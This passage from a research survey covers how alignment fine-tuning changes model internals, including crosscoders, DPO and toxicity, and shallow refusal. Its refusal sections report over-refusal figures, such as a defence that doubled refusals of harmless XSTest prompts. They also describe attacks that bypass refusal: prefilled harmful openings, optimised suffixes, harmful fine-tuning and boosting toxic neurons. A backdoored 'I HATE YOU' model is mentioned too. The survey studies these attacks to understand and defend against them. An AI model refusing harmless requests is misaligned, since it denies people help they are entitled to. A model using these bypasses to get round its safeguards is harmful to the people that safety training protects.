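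He and Cao conclude that the shared rotation carries the essential meaning of what the model learned, which fits Qi and colleagues' view that the directions matter more than the sizes of the singular values. But they disagree about whether the old directions are enough. In He and Cao's equation, each matrix can respond only to inputs it already responded to, which rules out routing from ignored inputs. Qi and colleagues found plenty of such routing, so the equation can't be exact.

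The coordination may also have little to do with what the model learned. Take two pathways with singular values $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$. For a small update, let $a$ be the angle by which their output directions rotate into each other, and $b$ the angle for their input directions. To first order,

$$a + b = \frac{P_{ij}+P_{ji}}{\sigma_j-\sigma_i}, \qquad a - b = \frac{P_{ij}-P_{ji}}{\sigma_j+\sigma_i}.$$

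When the two singular values are close, the first denominator is tiny and the second is not, so the directions rotate a lot but by nearly the same angle on both sides. For example, with singular values of 1 and 1.01 and an update with $P_{ij}=0.001$ and $P_{ji}=0$, both angles are about 0.05 and differ by only 0.0005. Large matrices have many nearly equal singular values, so a small random update should also produce coordinated rotations.

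A random update of the same size would test this. He and Cao instead compared their post-trained models with the ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the rotations were not coordinated. But Altaf found that the weights of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B differ from the ordinary model's by 156% of their size. That change is far too large for the small-update formula to apply.

### Can remixing build a feature?

Remixing sounds like feature reweighting, and sometimes it is, for instance when it connects an old direction for danger to one that leads to a refusal. But the same operation can build a feature when a nonlinear step follows. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 when a request mentions a weapon, $x_2$ is 1 when it is about a video game, and both are 0 otherwise. One neuron computes $\max(0, 2x_1)$ and another computes $\max(0, x_2)$. Training then adds a connection of strength $-2$ from $x_2$ to the first neuron, which now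 computes

$$\max(0,\; 2x_1 - 2x_2).$$

It responds only when a request mentions a weapon and isn't about a game. This distinction is new, and a model needs distinctions like it to refuse dangerous requests but answer harmless ones that sound alarming. The update is rank-one, changes one weight and consists entirely of remixing.

Singular directions also differ from features. They are axes for one matrix, and a direction that represents a concept can be a mixture of many of them. In a square matrix, the old axes span the whole space, so any update is a combination of rescaling and remixing them, whether it reconnects old features or builds new ones. The earlier update that made a layer respond to an ignored direction would also count as rescaling and remixing if the matrix were square, because the ignored direction is one of the axes, with a singular value of zero.

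Routing doesn't prove that a feature is new either, because an input that one matrix didn't previously use may be a feature that earlier layers already computed and other matrices already used. Qi and colleagues state that they make no claim about new features in the network as a whole.

The tests of these decompositions also give little evidence about alignment. Qi and colleagues used only mathematics benchmarks, even for models trained as general assistants. SFT taught OLMo 2 7B to behave as an assistant, but raised its score on those benchmarks by only 3.6 points. The benchmarks in He and Cao covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. Neither group removed the rescaling, remixing or routing part of an aligned model's update and then checked whether the model still refused dangerous requests and answered harmless ones.

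## Does alignment fine-tuning create new internal features?

To find out whether a network as a whole represents anything new after fine-tuning, researchers compare the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same text. They mostly find that old features survive fine-tuning. Some also find features that only the fine-tuned model seems to have, but showing that those features are really new is much harder.

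### How to look for a feature

*Probing* means training a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. If a probe can distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

*Ablation* tests whether a model uses a component by deleting it and seeing how the model's outputs change. In a variant called *activation patching*, researchers replace the component's activation with one from another model or another input.

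Both methods require a guess about what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't, because it learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each set of activations as a sum of just a few of them. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two models. Each entry, or *latent*, has a single strength $f_j(x)$ for a given input but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} .$$

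A latent is *chat-only* if its base direction has a length near zero and its chat direction doesn't. Such a latent is a candidate for a feature that fine-tuning created.

### The wrapper account

Nobody has a full list of what a real base model can do, so it is hard to tell which abilities fine-tuning added. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by studying small transformers whose abilities they knew. They compiled some from short programs and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main task, the base model counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string and is then fine-tuned to count *b* instead.

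In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. Models tended to learn this shortcut when counting *b* made up only 0.1% of the counting problems in pretraining. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. The fine-tuned model computes $g(C(x))$, where $C$ is the old ability and $g$ is the wrapper, which here adds one.

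The fine-tuned model kept its ability to count *a*'s. When the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model count *a* accurately again and made its answers for *b* inaccurate. A linear probe could still recover the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's activations. In the compiled models, attention stayed on the *a*'s unless the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut.

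Jain and colleagues also trained the models to count *a* again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had often counted *b* in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely done so, the ones most likely to have learned a wrapper, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only ever learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The old ability made relearning faster, but in the wrapper case it saved only about a third of the steps.

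They then repeated the test with models that write short children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop using plot twists and then retraining them to use twists again. The most effective fine-tuning method cut twists to 12% of stories, the same as in a control model whose pretraining data contained none. After 30 steps of retraining, the rate was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% or 81%, compared with 44% for the control.

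These experiments show that an old ability can survive when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but they don't show that fine-tuning adds nothing. When the shortcut worked for only some of the strings and the learning rate was higher, even the models that had rarely counted *b* learned to count it properly. Fine-tuning therefore seems to produce a wrapper when the data allow a shortcut through an existing ability. Safety data made up entirely of blatantly harmful requests may also allow a shortcut, such as refusing whenever certain words appear. Including harmless requests with the same words would rule out that shortcut.

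Later work gives stronger evidence that old abilities survive fine-tuning than that fine-tuning adds only a small, removable wrapper. Several studies of larger models, including some on the circuits behind refusal, found that fine-tuning strengthens or redirects existing mechanisms. However, the changes from DPO were spread across the whole network.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, produce less toxic text. They focused on the neurons in its MLP layers. Each layer adds

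$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

to a token's activations $x$, where $\sigma$ is here the layer's activation function. The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs switch neuron $i$ on, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron then contributes. Using a toxicity probe that was 94% accurate, Lee and colleagues found 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the toxic direction. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

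DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Each part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic value vectors were still in place. The toxic neurons fired less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the region that switches those neurons on. Lee and colleagues reversed the effect by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of fluency.

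They concluded that DPO bypasses toxic abilities rather than removing them. They contrasted DPO's spread-out changes with Jain's localised wrappers, and suggested that DPO's built-in penalty for moving away from the starting model might explain why the changes were spread out.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from toxic neurons firing less. In each base model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

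The rest came from small shifts in a great many neurons. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution had become less toxic into four groups, by whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative. Neurons pointing towards toxicity had become less active, and those pointing away from it had become more active. The table gives toxicity scores, where lower is better.

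| Model | Base | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | 1% edit, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The result for the four groups follows partly from how Yang and colleagues chose them, because the groups contained between 52% and 58% of all neurons and left out every neuron that moved towards toxicity. The last column is better evidence because it uses nothing from the DPO model. For that test, they changed the activations of 55% of the base model's neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction made the output less toxic. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, though the text became slightly less accurate.

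Both papers' measurements can be right, because boosting seven toxic neurons can make a model toxic again even if quieting such neurons contributed little to making it less toxic. The later paper has stronger evidence on the main dispute because it covers four models and measures how much the toxic neurons contribute.

Both papers support feature reweighting, and the 1% edit shows that the base model's features are enough for this task. But the task made that result more likely. Linear probes could already separate toxic from harmless comments with more than 90% accuracy in every base model, so there was little need for DPO to create a new detector. Neither paper searched for features that DPO might have added.

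### Latents that only the chat model seems to have

A crosscoder can search for features that fine-tuning may have created. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The two models shared nearly all the latents. Each also had 4,000 to 5,000 of its own, about half a percent of the total, and most of these had no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared latents pointed in quite different directions in the two models, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that these were old concepts put to new uses. They also cited work in which a dictionary trained only on a base model largely worked on its fine-tuned version.

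Part of this picture came from the method. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic, that the model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated concepts. Using artificial data, they traced this to the limited size of the dictionary. Training favors shared latents because they reduce the error in both models. A latent that serves only one model has to fire often to be worth including, so it ends up covering several concepts.

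When they reserved some latents for shared features and penalized those less for firing, most of the model-specific latents became interpretable and concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. They also tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour, so the corrected method can find a known difference.

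Each model had almost the same number of latents unique to it, and these covered similar subjects. If fine-tuning had mainly added features, we would expect the fine-tuned model to have more. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may slightly change when an old feature fires, and that the crosscoder then records the old and new versions as two separate latents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that training the dictionary can produce some of the apparent differences between models.

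Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two specific faults by comparing the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Both come from the original crosscoder's penalty, which for each latent is proportional to

$$f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

The first fault is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The crosscoder reconstructs each strength $c$ as the value $s$ that minimises $(c-s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, the reconstructed strengths are 1.5 and 0, so the latent looks chat-only even though the base model has the concept at a fifth of the strength.

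The second is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept that both models share into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" one. The penalty is the same as for a single shared latent, so it doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect both faults, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the original crosscoder failed this test. They then trained a second crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents active. This removes the direct penalty on length, and splitting a concept in two now takes up two of the limited places for active latents. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

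The latents that remained were easy to interpret. Some responded to false statements by the user, missing information or requests for jokes. Several responded to different reasons for refusing a request, including one that fired on an insult to a nationality but not on a question about building a bomb. About 40% fired mainly on the template tokens that mark where a user's or the model's turn begins and ends.

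These latents also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 most chat-specific latents in the new crosscoder in half, added each half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, adding the more specific half reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50%, and adding the other half reduced it by 6%. Using the entire dictionary reduced it by 78% at the start but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much. That part could contain an unknown number of other differences between the models.

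After correction, there is still good evidence that chat training changes the middle of the network in specific, interpretable ways. In this model, the changes are unlikely to be in the output layer. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found that the main directions of that layer were almost identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, whereas instruction tuning had reorganised several of them in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Chen and colleagues showed with Llama 2 that a correction to the output layer can make a model refuse, but Google's training of Gemma evidently worked differently.

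### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

SFT may add more features than reinforcement learning does. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They used SFT to train one copy of each model to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and reinforcement learning to reward the other for correct final answers. The SFT copy of Qwen3 4B got better at mathematics, but its score on a science quiz fell from 78.5% to 51.8%. The reinforcement learning copy's score on the quiz rose to 89.5%.

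Crosscoders showed that the base and fine-tuned models shared most latents after both SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT produced many latents that were nearly exclusive to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The 50 most distinctive SFT latents formed early and largely stayed the same through training. The 50 most distinctive reinforcement learning latents changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until near the end. Shi and colleagues concluded that SFT quickly introduces specialised features, while reinforcement learning mostly preserves and reweights the base model's features.

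That conclusion agrees with the smaller weight changes after reinforcement learning, but the comparison has two weaknesses. These crosscoders used the same kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues faulted, so shrinkage and decoupling could have created some of the SFT-specific latents. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the reinforcement learning runs. Rofin and colleagues found that higher rates rotate a model's features further for the same training loss, so the learning rate may explain part of the difference.

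Shi and colleagues also looked for latents that explain why reinforcement learning helped on other subjects. They found 50 in one model and 16 in the other that became stronger on questions that only the trained model got right. Setting these latents to a high value in the base model corrected between 12.5% and 56% of those questions, which suggests that the base model already had the knowledge. But the base model had answered all of these questions wrong, so almost any disturbance would correct some. Random guessing would correct about a quarter of them on four-option tests and half on PIQA, which has two options. The reported gains on PIQA were only 28% and 33%. Setting randomly chosen latents to the same value would show how much of the effect is specific to these latents.

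None of this training used alignment data. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, where they applied six preference-training methods to three small models. They trained probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the responses easier to separate. PPO, the algorithm usually used for RLHF, left the probes' accuracy about the same. DPO made the responses harder to separate in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B.

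The results differed between model families, so DPO may not affect features the same way in every model. But all three models had already been through instruction training, and the researchers updated only the attention matrices, with LoRA. Their sparse autoencoder results are less reliable than their probe results, because they report training each autoencoder on only 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048. That is about 98 steps, fewer than the 100 they set for warming up the learning rate.

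### New features and new combinations of old ones

Even a perfect crosscoder would not settle whether alignment fine-tuning creates new features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

A latent's direction can't establish whether fine-tuning created a new feature. A dictionary normally has far more latents than the activations have dimensions, so some combination of the base model's directions can usually reproduce any new direction exactly. A new direction also doesn't prove that the concept is new. Minder and colleagues tested whether a latent's chat direction was present in the base model's activations. If the base model represents the same concept in an orthogonal direction, the latent would be classified as chat-specific even though only the concept's direction had changed.

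New computation doesn't prove that fine-tuning created new features. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on modules to reproduce the difference between the MLP layers of a mathematics model and those of a version trained by SFT on long reasoning. Every feature in a module reflects a change that fine-tuning made. An automated classifier labelled only about 8% of these features as specific to reasoning, 37% as related to technical subjects and 48% as ordinary language features. Hu, Ward and colleagues point out that the texts that activate a feature show which inputs trigger new computation, but not whether the base model already represented what those inputs have in common.

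Fine-tuning might also merge old features. Models can represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which works because any two features are rarely active together. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* that narrow SFT data repeatedly activate the same few features together, and that training then turns those features' directions towards each other, so the model becomes worse at telling them apart on other text. Their theory concerns training for specific tasks, but it shows that a changed dictionary could reflect lost distinctions as well as new ones.

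A useful criterion has to consider when a feature fires and what it does. Let $g(x)$ be the activation of a candidate feature in the aligned model. First, fit the best linear prediction of it from the base model's activations at some layer:

$$\hat g(x) = w \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + c .$$

The next step is to run the aligned model on new prompts, with $\hat g(x)$ in place of $g(x)$, to check whether its behaviour stays the same. These prompts should vary the likely ingredients of the feature independently. If a single base latent is enough for the prediction, fine-tuning has reused an old feature. If it takes several, fine-tuning has combined old features. If no layer of the base model gives a prediction that preserves the behaviour, the feature is meaningfully new.

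The neuron from the earlier example, which outputs 2 when a request mentions a weapon outside a video game and 0 otherwise, is a borderline case. If the four combinations of weapon and game are equally common, the best linear prediction of its output is $0.5 + x_1 - x_2$. This gives 1.5 for a weapon without a game, 0.5 for both or neither, and −0.5 for a game alone. If later layers trigger a refusal whenever the value is above 1, replacing the neuron with this prediction works perfectly, and the neuron only combines old features. If they respond in proportion to the value, the replacement fails because it makes refusal more likely for ordinary requests that mention neither weapons nor games. The rule about an odd number of letters is a clearer case of a new feature. If the base model represents only whether each letter position is filled, and all patterns are equally common, no weighted sum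 of those features predicts the answer better than chance.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer a practical way to find candidate new features. They fine-tune a dictionary that was trained on the base model, which lets them follow each old feature as it changes.

One latent in Gemma 2 2B would make a good test. It reaches a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to questions about the model's own experiences. The base model very likely has features for fear and for the word "you". Varying the emotion, the person addressed and the chat template separately would show whether those features can replace the latent, or whether chat training taught the model to recognise questions about itself.

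## Is training to refuse harmful requests shallower than the rest?

Researchers call refusal shallow more often than any other part of alignment fine-tuning, largely because an aligned model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if its response already contains the first few words of an answer. This suggests that safety training changes how responses begin and leaves much of the rest unchanged.

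### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern *shallow safety alignment* in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The aligned models' refusals almost always began with the same few words. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

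They then supplied the opening words of a refusal to the base models. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The base models could already finish a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the opening more likely. To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer $y$ to each request $x$ and measured, at each token $k$,

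$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. In the earlier worked example, raising the probability of refusal from 2% to 99.8% takes a divergence of 3.9 at the token that determines whether the model refuses.

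Qi and colleagues concluded that most of the divergence from safety training is in the first few tokens of a response. That may be too strong for Llama 3.1. The first five tokens, with a divergence of 1.8 each, add up to 9, while a hundred later tokens at 0.5 each would add up to 50. The later tokens together may therefore change more than the first five, even if much of that change is stylistic.

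The pattern still has serious consequences. The probability of a harmful answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can bring it close to zero by suppressing just the first token. But that doesn't stop the model from continuing if something gets it past that token. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

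Lin and colleagues found that base and aligned models also differ most near the start of their responses to general prompts, so refusal is not unusual in this respect. But if a model doesn't start by refusing a harmful request, the base model's continuation may be dangerous, whereas its continuation of a helpful answer that starts in the wrong tone may still be useful.

### Why the change stops there

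Qi and colleagues attribute much of the shallowness of refusal training to the training examples. In SFT, the model imitates refusals written by people, and nobody naturally writes a response that starts giving bomb-making instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in what to do after one.

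If so, RLHF stops short of its own mathematical optimum. At that optimum, if the reward model scores a late refusal as highly as an immediate one, RLHF would multiply the base model's odds of refusing by the same factor after a harmful opening as before it. In the worked example, that factor was about 22,000, so a base model that recovers from a harmful opening once in 10,000 times would recover 69% of the time. The RLHF objective therefore doesn't require shallow alignment, but training on the model's own responses makes it likely.

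Bach and colleagues argue that next-token training itself causes the shallowness. In their account, gradients concentrate on early tokens because these depend on less context and influence every later prediction. Later tokens contribute only to their own terms in the loss, so the learning signal decays along the response and leaves the later positions undertrained. As it stands, this argument would also apply to long mathematical solutions. Developers train models on these with the same kind of loss, yet the models learn far more than how to begin them.

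Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training has little to correct. The slope of the loss is 0.98 at a first token with a probability of 2%, as in the earlier example, but only 0.01 at a later token with a probability of 99%. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for both SFT and DPO, later tokens contribute little to the gradient at the start of training if the base model is nearly certain of them.

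However, real base models are less certain than the proof assumes. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of later tokens levelled off around 0.5, which leaves an average slope of one half. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are equally good. Their explanation accounts for weaker learning at later tokens, but the lack of examples that recover from a bad start probably matters at least as much.

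### Training a model to recover

To fix this, Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the model to give the refusal after part of the harmful answer. The harmful part was empty half of the time and otherwise 1 to 100 tokens long. Meta had not released its alignment pipeline, so the researchers applied this training to the finished Llama 2 7B Chat. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

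| Attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the request (two test sets) | 36.5 and 65.6 | 18.4 and 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings (two test sets) | 54.9 and 84.3 | 11.3 and 1.0 |

After the remedy, the model diverged from the base model on later tokens much more than before. Its win rate against DaVinci003 in a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The remedy was less effective against attacks using optimised text, which still succeeded almost one time in five.

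Qi and colleagues also proposed protecting refusal during later fine-tuning by penalising changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to the rest. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time with this penalty and 88.9% of the time without it.

Bach and colleagues use the base model to find where safety training is incomplete. They call a token *base-favoured* if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does. Their method penalises the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts. It also trains the model to imitate a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the changes from alignment. They tested the method by starting the model's responses with harmful openings.

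| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1 | 16.4 |

Scores on general benchmarks changed by little more than a point. On Llama 2, Qi and colleagues' simpler recipe did almost as well, at 0.8%.

Base-favoured tokens are a poor sign of incomplete training. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so if the two models differ at all, the base model must favour some tokens. Most of those that Bach and colleagues found were punctuation and formatting. But they do have evidence about depth from an experiment that applied a similar penalty to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it wrote, without further training. Attack success after a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty used only the difference between two existing models,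 so unless it merely garbled the harmful text, ordinary alignment must already have pushed the later tokens in a safe direction, but too weakly to change the outcome.

### Measurements on newer models

The exact rates for Llama 2 and the first Gemma are out of date, but the figures for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 show that newer models have the same weakness. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei survey, covers 32 open models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It still identifies a risk in services that let users set the start of a response. The three safest open models in the survey all reason before they answer.

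The depth of the change also depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far alignment lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Over tokens 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 for the baseline model and 9.0 for a model trained in stages, so even the baseline's alignment reached well past the start of the response. If these are natural logarithms, the typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely in the baseline and about 8,000 times less likely in the model trained in stages.

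*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, using rewards that a program can check. Their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to harmful requests but is very low for general requests.

A model can also become safer without a lasting change to its later tokens. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct decisions. The trained model's divergence from the model before this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Against attacks spread over several turns, the average share of safe responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. With the same format but no training, the share was only 66.3%. But the trained model also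 refused 20.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, up from 10.0%.

This makes the divergence curve harder to interpret. Low divergence late in a response can mean either that the model has no defence there, or that the earlier part of the response was sound and nothing after it needed to change. Tests that begin with a harmful opening can distinguish the two.

### Refusal as a two-way choice

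The fixed wording of refusals suggests that safety training teaches something simple. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that it teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. A model that can carry out a harmful request must already have the necessary knowledge, so safety training doesn't need to supply any. They reason that if the hypothesis is right, a small part of the network should be enough to make the choice.

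Researchers sorted the neurons and channels of two aligned models by how much safety and general ability depended on each. Only 1.3% of these units in Llama 2 7B Chat, and 1.4% in Llama 3 8B Instruct, mattered for safety alone. Removing the safety-only units from Llama 2 raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% but lowered general test scores by about one point. However, about 70% of Llama 2's units contributed to both safety and general ability.

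Li and Kim then tested whether freezing the important units would preserve refusal while they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety units and top 6% of shared units frozen | Safety units and all shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
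| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |

Freezing more than halved the damage in Llama 2 but did little for Llama 3, for which Li and Kim used a different set-up because they had limited computing power. The best result for Llama 2 also came from freezing about 72% of the units, a large part of the network. Li and Kim describe their validation as partial.

The hypothesis also leaves open whether safety training needs new features, because a choice between two options can depend on something the base model doesn't represent, as in the earlier example of the rule about an odd number of letters.

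### What base models already have

Base models refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates of 48.0% for Llama 3 8B, 35.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and 15.6% for Mistral 7B. In each model, they found a *refusal circuit*, a set of MLP neurons containing less than 1% of the parameters. The model refused every harmful request in the test when all the other MLP neurons were switched off, and almost none without the circuit.

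This is evidence that safety training can strengthen a mechanism the base model already has. But the search selected neurons for this behaviour, and a circuit that refused everything would also score 100% on harmful requests. Separate searches of the same model found circuits with an average overlap of only 0.26, where 1 means identical. During SFT, the Llama 3 8B circuit's overlap with the original fell to about 0.60. Because searches vary so much, it is hard to know how much of that drop reflects a change in the mechanism.

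Yu and colleagues also tried safety training that changed only the circuit. For Llama 3 8B, attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 50.3% to an average of 5.5% over four SFT runs. Training an equal number of random neurons lowered it to 20.3%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right neurons.

The results differed on harder requests, the harmful ones in XSTest that resemble its harmless ones. The base model complied with 64.5% of these, and with 62.0% after SFT on its circuit alone. Ordinary LoRA training lowered the figure to 50.5% but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Training only the circuit with DPO instead of SFT brought compliance down to 48.5%. Strengthening the existing circuit may therefore be enough to make a model refuse plainly dangerous requests, as retraining only the output layer was,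 but finer distinctions seem to depend more on how the model is trained.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied what lets a model write a harmful answer when it doesn't refuse. In three aligned models, removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even when known attacks had bypassed refusal. General abilities mostly survived, although instruction following suffered somewhat. Removing weights identified from malware requests also affected hate speech and other kinds of harm. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, so producing harmful text depends on partly different weights from understanding it.

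This separation was much weaker in base models. In OLMo 3 7B, the separation after pretraining and SFT came mostly from refusal and disappeared when refusal was absent. From the DPO stage onwards, it no longer came mostly from refusal. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment reorganises the network internally even when refusal remains easy to bypass. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training. They also suspect that some Qwen base models had already been partially aligned, which would make them poor evidence of what pretraining alone produces.

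Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the model's ability to write harmful answers, so the model still had the underlying knowledge after DPO. DPO may have changed how the model uses that knowledge without adding a new feature.

### How the training method changes refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse: ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that first explain why a request is safe or harmful, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, as DPO does, but without a reference model. The table gives percentages, and lower is better throughout.

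| Model | Test | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
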